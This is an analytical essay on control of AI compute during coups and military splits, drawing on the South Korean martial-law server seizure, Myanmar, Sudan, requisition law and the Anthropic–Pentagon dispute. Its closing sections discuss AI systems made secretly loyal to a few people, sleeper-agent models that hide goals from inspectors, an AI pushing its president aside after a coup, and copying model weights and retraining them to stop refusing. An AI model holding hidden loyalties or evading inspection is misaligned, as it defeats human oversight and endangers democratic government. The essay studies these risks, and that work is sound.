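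Two military agencies were involved. The Asia Business Daily reported that officers of the Defense Intelligence Command helped secure the server room, and that a military court issued a warrant for the arrest of its commander, Moon Sang-ho, on suspicion of ordering the deployment. Jeong Seong-woo, a division head at the Defense Counterintelligence Command, told a parliamentary committee on 10 December that his commander, Yeo In-hyung, had verbally ordered him to copy the servers and take them away. The newspaper reported his testimony in *Female Doll Commander Orders Election Commission Server Securing*, whose English headline garbles Yeo's name.

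Jeong asked the command's lawyers whether copying the servers would be lawful, and whether his men could take the servers themselves if copying proved impossible. All seven lawyers objected strongly. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) identifies their head as Colonel Yoon Bi-na, who said the seizure would break both the constitution and the Martial Law Act because a search requires a specific criminal allegation. Jeong also thought a court might reject the data as illegally obtained, in which case any evidence of fraud would be of little use to the president.

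Won counts the lawyers among the hidden heroes of the night, but the timing makes their influence hard to measure. Parliament voted just after 1 a.m. to demand an end to martial law, and Jeong consulted the lawyers between about 1 and 2 a.m. *Police Secure Testimony That 'Prosecutors Also Come to the National Election Commission'*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that the counterintelligence troops waiting near the commission withdrew after the vote. Nobody knows whether the troops would have followed the legal advice if the vote had failed.

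The Korea Times (2024) describes claims that some of these troops thought their orders were illegal and deliberately wasted time on trivial activities when they arrived. Kim Dae-woo, the command's head of investigations, allegedly beat a major who questioned the mission, then forced him onto a bus to the commission. No court is known to have confirmed this story.

Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who had no connection to the servers, may have done as much to protect them by holding up the helicopters carrying troops to parliament. The helicopters needed his approval to enter Seoul's airspace, and he refused three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flights were for. Won estimates that this delayed them by 40 minutes, which gave members of parliament time to gather and vote. The troops at the commission withdrew after the vote.

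The courts have since treated the operation at the commission as part of the insurrection. On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment. It gave Kim Yong-hyun, the former defence minister, 30 years, and Noh Sang-won, a retired intelligence commander, 18 years. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* lists the attempt to control the election commission among the acts the court relied on. Yoon and the prosecutors appealed, and the Seoul High Court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

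Noh had also planned a separate unit to investigate the alleged fraud, and police obtained testimony that its first order was to secure the servers. In May 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Noh's two-year sentence for obtaining agents' personal data for the unit (Financial News, *Supreme Court Upholds Roh Sang-won's Two-Year Prison Sentence*, 2026). A month later a lower court sentenced Kim Yong-hyun to three years for leaking a list of more than 40 intelligence personnel to Noh (The Korea Times, 2026).

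The district court ruled on more junior officers on 27 August 2026. It sentenced two men from the Intelligence Command to seven years each. Prosecutors had accused them of joining in plans to occupy the commission and arrest its staff. The court acquitted Ko Dong-hui, the command's former head of planning, who had helped to secure the server room. According to Financial News' *Kim Hyun-tae, former 707th Special Mission Group commander, sentenced to 12 years* (2026), the judges could not conclude that Ko had known of any purpose to undermine the constitution. This is fair to Ko, but if an officer's guilt depends on what he knew, he has less reason to ask what an order is for.

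Herald Business reports that prosecutors and police searched the same commission's servers in June 2026 while investigating a shortage of ballot papers in local elections. The state could therefore gain access to the servers through an ordinary criminal investigation. In December 2024 the soldiers held the server room for a few hours but never had the authority to search it.

### Silence, leverage and data

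The soldiers had different aims in each country, and this affected how much help they needed and whether a second site could frustrate them.

| | Myanmar | Sudan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they sought | Silence from opponents | Leverage to get Darfur reconnected | Data that might show election fraud |
| Help they needed from civilian staff | Little on the first night, but daily cooperation afterwards | Engineers to shut the networks down | Almost none to take photographs, probably more to copy the servers |
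| Effect of a backup site | None reported | Partial recovery within days | None reported |

Port Sudan helped because the RSF did not control it. A backup site in Myanmar would probably have made little difference, since the army held every major city and could have sent the same order to the second site. In South Korea, a backup would have preserved the election records if soldiers had carried off the servers, but it could not have kept the data secret and might even have given the soldiers another place to look.

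The civilians' behaviour also depended on who seemed to be winning. Telenor was dealing with an army that already held the capital and the ministries. Jeong's lawyers gave their advice while parliament was defeating the president's plan, so refusing was less risky for them than it would have been for an engineer in Yangon. Both cases fit Singh's account of coups, although the lawyers may well have objected whichever side was winning.

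### How far the cases apply to AI compute

These cases involved communications networks and record systems, so applying them to AI compute requires inference. They are fairly strong evidence that soldiers who hold an AI data centre could stop everyone else from using it. In Myanmar, for example, men who could not tell the cables apart took most of the country's internet users offline.

The evidence that soldiers could use a seized data centre is much weaker. Shutting down a network is far simpler than running an AI cluster, yet Myanmar's army had trouble even with networks once it wanted to block some services and keep others. It managed mainly because the companies and their staff kept working. An AI company's engineers might also keep working under threat, but their work would be more difficult, and a reluctant engineer can do difficult work badly without anyone noticing.

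Telenor's conduct also casts doubt on one of the safeguards in the hypothetical case of the rebel battalion, where the company's head office held the credentials and was out of reach. Telenor's head office was in Norway, but the company still complied, partly to protect its staff in Myanmar. A foreign AI company with staff inside an occupied building might hand over credentials for the same reason. If the credentials are kept abroad, the head office makes that decision, but it is still under pressure to protect its staff.

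The South Korean case is the closest parallel to a seizure of model weights, because an intruder can also copy election records. It provides little evidence of how difficult the copying would be, because the court found only that the soldiers recorded the systems, and the attempt collapsed within hours.

Sudani restored much of its service from another city ten days after the first outage. This may be the hardest result for an AI company to repeat, because the company would need to already have a copy of the model weights and enough spare chips and electricity somewhere else.

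## How privately owned compute differs from military property

The soldiers in Yangon and Khartoum gave their orders to companies because companies ran the networks. Companies also own most AI compute. Their share of the total performance of known AI supercomputers rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 to about 15 per cent. The rest has mixed owners or belongs to private projects that got more than a quarter of their money from a government. Companies publish less about their machines than public bodies do, so their true share may be higher.

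A government that owns little compute can still rent it, but for most countries that means renting from foreign companies. Hammond-Errey (2026), in *Architectures of AI*, cites an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70 per cent of the global cloud market. She argues that this kind of concentration leaves most states, especially small ones, less free to decide when to use force. The estimate covers ordinary cloud services as well as AI chips, so it is only a rough guide to their share of AI compute.

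### A company data centre and a weapons depot

The table compares a typical company data centre with a typical state weapons depot.

| | Company data centre | State weapons depot |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | A company, often alongside a landlord, lenders and customers with rights of their own | The state |
| Who gives orders | Managers, within the law and the company's contracts | Officers or officials, in a chain that ends with the head of government |
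| Who guards it | Private guards, who call the police if they need help | Soldiers or a specialised armed force |
| Duties of staff | An employment contract, which they can end | Military discipline or strict security rules |
| Penalty for disobedience | Dismissal, perhaps a lawsuit | For soldiers, a court martial, with death as the maximum penalty for mutiny in the United States |
| Foreign owners and customers | Common | None, though an ally's territory may host the weapons |
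| Secrecy | Location usually public, customers' work confidential | Contents secret, and often the location too |

The contrast is less sharp where private contractors run military facilities. Contractors operate the American nuclear weapons laboratories and the Texas plant that assembles warheads, but the government owns the sites, the material and the weapons. If a contractor refused to work, the government could replace it without taking anyone's property.

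A company's private guards could not hold off a battalion, so the company would lose custody of its data center almost at once. Guards at a military depot might fight, but they belong to the armed forces or work closely with them, so a split in the army could spread to them too. The company's staff are less involved in the conflict, and its engineers can resign if they dislike an order, while a soldier who leaves a depot is a deserter. This makes the engineers harder for a faction to use, but it also means a lawful government can't count on them.

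Unlike seizing a warhead, seizing a compute cluster may cut off foreign customers, such as a hospital or a bank. Their government will want to know from whoever took the site when service will resume.

### How a government can take or direct private compute

Requisition is a government's compulsory taking or use of private property in an emergency. An American president needs a legal basis for it, and the leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War and hours before a planned strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Without sending soldiers, Sawyer appointed the companies' own presidents as managers for the government. He told them to follow his directions, which they did under protest. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the seizure was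 unlawful.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute supported Truman's order, and in 1947 Congress had decided against letting presidents seize plants to settle labour disputes. Being commander in chief did not entitle him to take private property at home to keep factories running. Justice Robert Jackson added a scale, still used by lawyers, on which a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will.

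A president who wanted AI compute would therefore look for a statute, most obviously the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets a president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require a company to accept defence orders and fill them before its other work. A company that wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, and the people responsible can be imprisoned for up to a year. The government could probably use the Act to make a data centre run its computing jobs first, but it could not use the Act to take the building, because the requisition power lapsed in 1953. A separate provision in the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain compulsory defence orders. Congress had factories in mind, however, and it is doubtful whether renting out computing time counts as producing the "articles or materials" the provision covers.

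The Communications Act of 1934 goes further in one respect by letting a president who has proclaimed a war or the threat of one close facilities for wire communication or put a government department in charge of them. A lawyer could plausibly apply this power to the cables that serve a data centre, but less easily to the chips inside. Closing the network might still be enough for a government that only wanted to stop a cluster from serving users elsewhere.

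Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the government must pay just compensation for private property it takes for public use. During the Second World War the Army took over a commercial laundry in Omaha, and in 1949 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owner for lost customers as well as rent for the plant. An AI company's customers can switch to a rival within days, so by that reasoning even a short requisition could be expensive. In 1952, however, the Court held that the government owed oil companies nothing for terminals in Manila that the Army had blown up to keep them from the Japanese. If courts followed that case, a government that wrecked a data centre to keep a faction from using it might not have to pay for it.

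Owners of compute in China have much weaker protection. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, once the state has ordered mobilisation, organisations and individuals must let it requisition civilian resources, with compensation for their losses. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress normally decides whether to mobilise, but in an emergency the State Council (the cabinet) and the Central Military Commission can act first and report to it. Unlike the steel companies, a Chinese company could not realistically expect a court to stop a requisition. The state can therefore act faster when its leadership is united. But a split in the high command would divide the Commission, one of the two bodies that authorise emergency requisitions.

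### Requisition when the government is disputed

These emergency powers belong to an office, so a company has to know who holds it. A rebel general has no power of requisition, but a president carrying out a self-coup formally keeps all of his powers. It can be less clear who holds the office when a president's capacity to serve is disputed. Under the 25th Amendment, the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare an American president unable to serve. If he contests this and they insist, Congress has up to 21 days to decide between them. During that time, a company could receive contradictory orders, each supported by a respectable legal argument.

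American courts have avoided choosing between rival governments. In *Luther v. Borden* (1849), the Supreme Court left it to Congress and the president to decide which of two rival governments had lawfully ruled Rhode Island in the 1840s. Courts have been more willing to rule on debts once a rebellion is over. In *Williams v. Bruffy* (1877), a Virginian had owed money to Pennsylvania merchants, but the money went to the Confederate government under a Confederate law that confiscated debts to northerners. The Court held that this payment did not cancel the debt and that his estate still owed the merchants. A company that gave a faction its customers' data or computing time might similarly still owe the customers.

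The Defense Production Act pushes the other way. It protects a company from damages for anything it does to comply with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A rough calculation (an illustration, from no source) shows how much that could matter. Suppose a company thinks an order has probability *r* of being lawful. Refusing a lawful order would cost it *P*, and obeying an unlawful one would cost it *D*. It does better by obeying when

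*r* > *D*/(*P* + *D*).

If obeying an unlawful order would cost the company as much (*D*) as refusing a lawful one (*P*), it obeys only orders that are more likely than not to be lawful. If legal protection reduces *D* to a tenth of *P*, it obeys any order with more than a 9 per cent chance of being lawful. This protection is useful in an ordinary emergency, when a legitimate government needs quick cooperation, but in a self-coup it encourages companies to obey orders before challenging them in court.

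A company that sues after the government seizes its compute may get a ruling too late to help. The Supreme Court settled the steel case in 55 days, which is very quick for that court but far too slow for a crisis like Yoon's, which ended within hours.

### Companies that refused

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, became essential to Ukraine's army soon after the Russian invasion of February 2022. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones against the Russian fleet in Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the coast, disconnecting the drones. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that coverage there was already off and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to switch it on. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.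 In 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Musk had also ordered coverage cut in areas including part of Kherson during a Ukrainian counter-offensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Declining to extend a service to a new area is easier to defend than withdrawing it from troops already using it. In either case, Ukraine's government could not legally compel SpaceX to provide service, because a state's power of requisition stops at its borders. SpaceX decided where the Ukrainian soldiers' terminals would work. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it was buying Starlink services for Ukraine, which gave a government some contractual say over decisions that Musk had been making himself.

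The best-documented case of an AI company refusing its own government is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used national security versions of Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

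On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. He said that if it refused he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. The Pentagon would still use Claude for up to six months.

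The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, described the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic said that Claude was not ready for safe use in the two areas, while the Pentagon said that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools could safely do. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, denied it a fair procedure and misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. She rejected a claim based on *Youngstown* because Anthropic had not shown that Trump's order clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. She noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

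Anthropic had brought a second case in Washington because Hegseth had also used a different statute, which defined supply chain risk more broadly. In April, the appeals court there refused to suspend that designation while it heard the case. It weighed the limited financial harm to one company against the harm of having judges manage how the military gets vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains, the majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under the statute without any bad motive, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's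 public advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

Only one of the two designations therefore remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no question of wide legal importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since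 2018. The court had not announced a decision on rehearing by late November.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once it was deployed. The limits on use were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. A Pentagon official at first told the court that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. The government later dropped that argument and argued instead that a future version might contain something harmful. Anthropic could therefore exercise its "veto" only by refusing new terms or declining to supply new models.

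SpaceX had much more power over Ukraine's forces because it ran a live service that it could restrict from one day to the next. This difference would matter just as much if the army split. On this evidence, a faction that took over a military system with a model already on it could keep using the model without the developer's consent, although it would still need the staff, power and machines to run it. If the model ran in the developer's own data centres instead, the faction would need the developer's cooperation every day.

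The government never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether the Act can force a company to remove its restrictions or retrain a model. The supply chain designation was probably the stronger threat. The Act's $10,000 fine would be negligible for a company of Anthropic's size, whereas Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

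### Commercial data centres on Army land

The US Army is inviting companies to build data centres inside its bases, which mixes private ownership with military custody. In March 2026 it conditionally selected investment firms to build and run data centres on unused land at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers on at least 4 bases* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that the Army would get access to computing power in exchange for the land. The Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, called the Fort Bliss project the Pentagon's first data centre on the scale of the largest commercial ones. *Bị người dân khắp nơi xua đuổi, các trung tâm dữ liệu*, a Vietnamese news report from Soha, names the developers as Carlyle at Fort Bliss and CyrusOne at Dugway.

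On 19 November the Army offered land at nine bases, each in a different state, with proposals due by 18 January 2027. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) lists the bases, which include Fort Bragg, Fort Hood and several depots. One of the depots is Blue Grass in Kentucky, where the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in 2023. This time the Army mainly wants power stations. It prefers bids that also include a data centre, but will reject bids for a data centre alone.

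National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) describes the Army's leases, which initially run for 25 years. Developers must raise their own money and find their own customers, since the Army does not promise to buy electricity or computing. They must be American companies with majority American ownership. The Army prefers rent in kind but, unlike in the March deals, does not specify computing power. Its first choice of data centre is a secure site that can handle classified work. By law the military can normally revoke such a lease at will, but the Army secretary can waive that right if doing so promotes national defence or the public interest.

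These terms don't say who would control the computing in a mutiny, so what follows is inference.

Authority would be divided even in normal times. The company would decide what ran on its machines, subject to its contracts, while the base commander would decide who entered the base. Some of the sites are under exclusive federal jurisdiction, which limits the power of state and local authorities. If control of the federal government were in dispute, a governor or the state police would have less authority to intervene at those sites than at a data centre in an ordinary business park.

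The company would control its building, but the Army would control the base around it. A commander who joined a faction would not need to storm the building, because his soldiers would already control the gate and could keep the engineers in or out. The company would be a guest on the base, as the Americans were at Incirlik, but without comparable armed guards.

The company would be able to use most of the data centre, but perhaps not all of it. If the Army takes its rent in computing power, some Army staff will presumably have working accounts, and a faction that included them could use the Army's share until someone cut off their access. Doing that from outside might be difficult at a site for classified work, because such systems are usually isolated from ordinary networks. The company's head office might have no more control over them than Anthropic had over the Claude models it delivered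 to the Pentagon.

When one developer runs both a data centre and its power station, fewer parties can deny use of the data centre. The battalion in the earlier hypothetical case had about a 34 per cent chance of winning over all three independent parties. With only two, the chance rises to 0.7², or 49 per cent, on the same assumptions. The Army also favours power supplies that can run independently for up to 90 days. These protect the base against storms and enemy attacks, but they would also make it harder for a lawful government to stop a rebel-held site by cutting the electricity.

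The developer would gain some power over the base in return. It must start supplying the base with electricity within an hour of a grid failure and continue for at least 14 days, so the soldiers would depend on the company's engineers during a blackout. If a mutiny coincided with a blackout, those engineers could bargain with the commander, although they would be inside the base he commands.

These sites are safer than commercial ones for a united government, because they have American owners and better physical protection, and they put computing close to the forces that need it. They are less safe if the army is the threat, because the army has custody of them before any crisis begins and there may be fewer outsiders able to refuse it. How much less safe depends on terms not yet settled for most of the sites, including whether the Army gives up its right to revoke the lease and whether head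 offices can still control the machines.

### Whether private ownership is a safeguard

Private ownership can protect against a rogue force because the force needs help from people outside the chain of command, as in the hypothetical case, and a company can refuse to help without committing mutiny. *Youngstown* adds some legal protection, because the steel companies could challenge Sawyer in court even though he was acting for the president. A state-run AI project would lack much of this protection, since its staff would work for the government whose leadership was in dispute.

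The argument against relying on companies is partly about democracy, since voters can remove a president but not the head of SpaceX. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier of essential military AI keeping control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what it will do. This objection is weaker for Anthropic, which has limited control over the models it has delivered, but it applies fully to Starlink. A government facing a mutiny might urgently need computing power to restore its communications or run public services, and a company that withheld it while waiting to see who won could do as much harm as one that had joined the rebels.

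Companies have not reliably defended lawful government either. Telenor followed the junta's orders within days of the coup in Myanmar. A self-coup leader would be harder to refuse, because he could offer contracts as well as make threats, and he would need only one willing supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If four companies could each supply a suitable model and each had an independent 70 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all four refused would be 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. Competition therefore makes any one company's refusal less effective when a president is choosing between suppliers. It helps a battalion that holds one building much less, because a rival company can't take over machines that belong to someone else.

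Private ownership is therefore a better safeguard against mutineers than against a president who is seizing power, and it works only while the company can withhold something. The Washington ruling gives companies a reason to give up that ability. On National Law Review's reading, the government could now designate a software company as a supply chain risk merely because the company can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. A supplier that wants military contracts would then benefit from showing that it can't interrupt its service. That would reassure a commander in wartime, but if his unit later mutinied, the supplier couldn't stop it from using the system.

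## What a faction would gain by holding AI compute

A unit that mutinies with a model already on its own machines can keep using it, but a unit that storms a company's data centre can't log in to the machines it captures. The value of the data centre depends on the unit's aim, which might be to use the models, deny them to the government, use the site to bargain, or display it as a sign that the unit now rules. The table is an inference from how AI clusters work and from the nuclear and telecom cases.

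| Gain | What the holder would need | How soon the gain would probably fade |
|---|---|---|
| Using the models | Credentials, readable weights, skilled staff, power, cooling and network links, all at once | Within hours if the company or utility cuts the site off, otherwise over months as opponents get newer models |
| Denying them to the government | Control of the building or of any one input | Minutes to weeks, depending on spare capacity elsewhere |
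| Bargaining with the site | An intact site, a believable threat to it and an opponent who needs it back | As fast as the opponent can replace the service |
| Displaying the site | An audience that recognises it, and officers who haven't chosen a side | Days at most |

### Using the models

To run a large model, operators load the weights into the memory of many chips, split each request among them and send the answer back over a network. They need credentials that the control software accepts and weights they can read. A developer can encrypt the weights and keep the key at another site, so that a faction that seizes the drives cannot read the weights without the key.

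A faction would also need skilled staff, because large clusters break down often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. A failure disrupts answering requests less than it disrupts training, since other machines can carry on, but somebody still has to find and replace the bad parts. The largest sites draw as much electricity as a city, and their backup generators run only while fuel keeps arriving. Without outside connections, at best only the people in the building could use the model, and even they might be locked out if the site checks credentials against a system at head office.

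A faction with all of these would still gain only the seized model's advantage over any it could have had without a fight. Anyone can download some capable models for free and run them on a few machines. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, mentions a claim by the startup AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the software flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unprompted, so this doesn't make the small models equal to Mythos, but it does reduce what a faction would gain from the seizure.

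A coup that lasts a night leaves little time for a model to do anything useful. A model could do more in a long civil war, such as sifting captured documents or planning supplies, but over that time it would fall behind newer models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of the cybersecurity tasks leading models complete reliably doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. If other work followed the same trend, then after six months a model that was not updated after the seizure could handle tasks only about 40 per cent as long as the newest models could, and after a year only about 17 per cent as long. This gap matters only if the government can still get the newer models, and it might not be able to while fighting for its capital.

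### Denial, bargaining and display

Cutting off others' access to the models takes far less skill, as the soldiers in Myanmar and Sudan showed with telephone networks. The effect depends on what else the government can use. A developer that serves its model from several sites could redirect requests within minutes if the other sites had spare capacity. A government whose only copy of a military model ran at one classified site might be without it for weeks. Stopping a training run would not erase all its progress, because developers save the partly trained model at intervals, but they would need another cluster to continue. Destroying the chips would make the loss last longer, but it would leave the faction with nothing to use and very little to bargain with.

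A rough formula (an illustration, from no source) shows how bargaining power would shrink. Suppose that the outage costs the government *c* a day and that it expects to need *T* days to replace the service. If it refuses to negotiate, it thinks the faction will destroy chips worth *R* with probability *d*. The most it should concede is worth about

*cT* + *dR*.

With invented figures of $20 million a day, 30 days, $10 billion of chips and a 10 per cent chance of destruction, the formula gives $1.6 billion. Once the government has moved the service elsewhere, *T* is zero and $1 billion remains. The company would bear the loss of the chips, so the government might care less about the second term than the formula assumes.

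Ukraine's warheads kept their bargaining value for more than two years because other governments feared what might happen to the weapons. A faction holding an AI site would instead get most of its leverage from customers who had lost service, and those customers would look for a substitute.

The value of AI compute as a symbol of power is more doubtful. Rivals have wanted nuclear weapons as symbols of rule even when they couldn't fire them, but few citizens could recognise a particular data centre, and if services they rely on failed, they might conclude that the faction can't govern. Davidson described to Filan a tactic from Singh's book in which plotters gather the senior officers, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others support it. A television station would probably be more useful than an AI assistant to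 a faction announcing its victory, because an assistant can't create this shared belief. It answers each user in private, so an officer can't tell what it tells his colleagues.

### Copying the weights

A faction that occupied a data center could copy a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, onto an ordinary portable drive. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, whereas the government can detect a missing warhead by counting those left in the depot. The company's records might show who had read the file, but the occupiers could control those records too.

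Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people had access to readable weights while a faction held a site, and that each independently had a 5 per cent chance of making a copy that nobody ever found. The chance that no such copy existed would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Even after retaking the site, the government would have to assume that somebody else had the model. The nearest nuclear parallel is Russia's poorly recorded material in 1992, when an insider could steal some without anyone noticing, although theft at least reduced the amount left at the site, which copying weights would not do.

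Of the four parts of control, the company and the lawful government would lose more of their ability to deny others the model than of their ability to use it. The company would normally have its own copy and could keep using it. But even after the site was retaken, the company could not stop others from running their copy, correct its faults or monitor it for misuse, and whoever held that copy could retrain it to stop refusing requests.

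A stolen copy is useless if it is encrypted and the thief has no key. A few servers can run one copy of a model, but serving a whole army takes a large cluster. The copy would also become outdated at the rate just described, since its holder would probably lack the staff and chips to train a successor. So a faction that escaped with the weights might have a useful adviser and a dangerous hacking tool, but only for some months.

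### Replacing the people a coup needs

All of this assumes that the faction has to break in, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are more worried about people who already have access. Their April 2025 report, published by the research institute Forethought, considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at work such as weapons design, strategic planning and cyberattack. The first of their three premises is that such systems could replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs.

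Even dictators have depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. Davidson told Filan that a military regime in Ghana handed power back after discontent spread through much of society, because the country could not function without those people. If AI systems could do their jobs, a strike or mass resignation would no longer put the same pressure on a ruler.

Arms manufacturers already make the aircraft and missiles that armies fight with, but when Filan asked Davidson whether one had ever used its products to stage a coup, Davidson knew of none. He thinks there are two reasons. Weapons need soldiers, who were trained by the armed forces and feel bound by the law, and several manufacturers would have to conspire. But he thinks AI could remove both obstacles, because fully autonomous weapons would not need soldiers and the market for the most advanced AI might shrink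 to one to three companies.

The reply is convincing if armies replace their soldiers, but much weaker if they only equip them with better machines, because drones that need mechanics, fuel drivers and crews still leave many people who can refuse orders. No army has yet replaced its soldiers to the extent the reply assumes, so for now the reply applies better to a possible future army than to an existing one.

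### Making systems loyal to a few

The second premise is that someone could make AI systems loyal, openly or secretly, to one person or a small group. Davidson thinks a head of state could make them openly loyal without any brilliant strategy. During a period of tension with China, an American president might argue that military AI must obey the commander in chief, just as drones have never checked whether an order was lawful. Opponents would point out that this would let him stage a coup, but he might have enough supporters to adopt the policy anyway. Davidson believes such an army would clearly violate the intent of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text prohibits one.

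A technical objection is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably do what a particular person wants, which researchers call the alignment problem. A prudent president would not stake his life on such a system. Davidson replies that the president only has to believe the system is loyal. If the president is wrong, the coup may still succeed, and the AI may push him aside afterwards. This answers the objection, but it also means that progress on alignment could make this kind of coup more tempting. Davidson concedes that the risk would rise if everyone knew that researchers had solved the problem.

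Filan also suggested that a coup would be harder if the systems' loyalties were as varied as people's. Davidson replied that it might be enough for 10 per cent of them to be secretly loyal, provided the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This is Singh's theory applied to machines. A system designed to stand aside whenever the law is in dispute may look neutral, but in practice it helps whoever moves first.

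Secret loyalty also has to survive testing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect that inspectors would struggle to detect hidden loyalties, especially in a system much more advanced than the inspectors' own. They cite experiments with "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to hide a goal until a certain signal appeared. These experiments show that a model can hide a goal, but they are weaker evidence for the worst case in their report, in which a company's chief executive has each generation of AI pass a secret loyalty to the next until it reaches the army.

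### Gaining exclusive access

The third premise is that a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* gives reasons to expect this. Developers use their best systems internally before anyone outside the company sees them, and might never release some of them. If those systems can do AI research, the leading company can use them to pull further ahead. The result could be an "unconstrained and undetected" build-up of power that outsiders have no chance to resist.

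However, leads in AI have usually been short because rivals catch up, and a government or parliament with comparable systems could use them to resist the faction. A lead of a few months might still be long enough if the faction used it to install AI systems loyal to it, since those would remain after the lead was gone.

Davidson himself is cautious about this premise. He told Filan it is "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access alone would be enough. He expects plotters would use it mainly for advice on getting loyal systems into the government and the army. They might instead build new weapons in automated factories, but he says this depends on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligent AI.

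The three premises are not equally important. Davidson thinks open loyalty in an automated army could be enough even if everybody had equally good AI. If he is right, having many competing developers would make the world safer but still leave it exposed to a president who controls what the army buys. Keeping human soldiers in charge of the army's weapons would remove much more of the risk.

### People with lawful access

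The report identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. A colonel who has to seize a data centre is a poor candidate by comparison. Arriving with armed men would prompt the company and the utility to cut him off, and he would then have to persuade frightened engineers to work. A president can order the same systems through the defence budget, and a chief executive can tell his staff to run them. Neither has to seize anything, and both may appear to be acting normally for a long time.

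Davidson's reading of history also supports this ranking. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, while elected leaders in Hungary and Venezuela dismantled the checks on their power step by step. He admits that the corporate version is more speculative. The usual precedent is from Central America, where a rich American fruit company helped arrange a coup in a poor country. Filan suggested the Wagner mutiny as a near-example of a mercenary coup.

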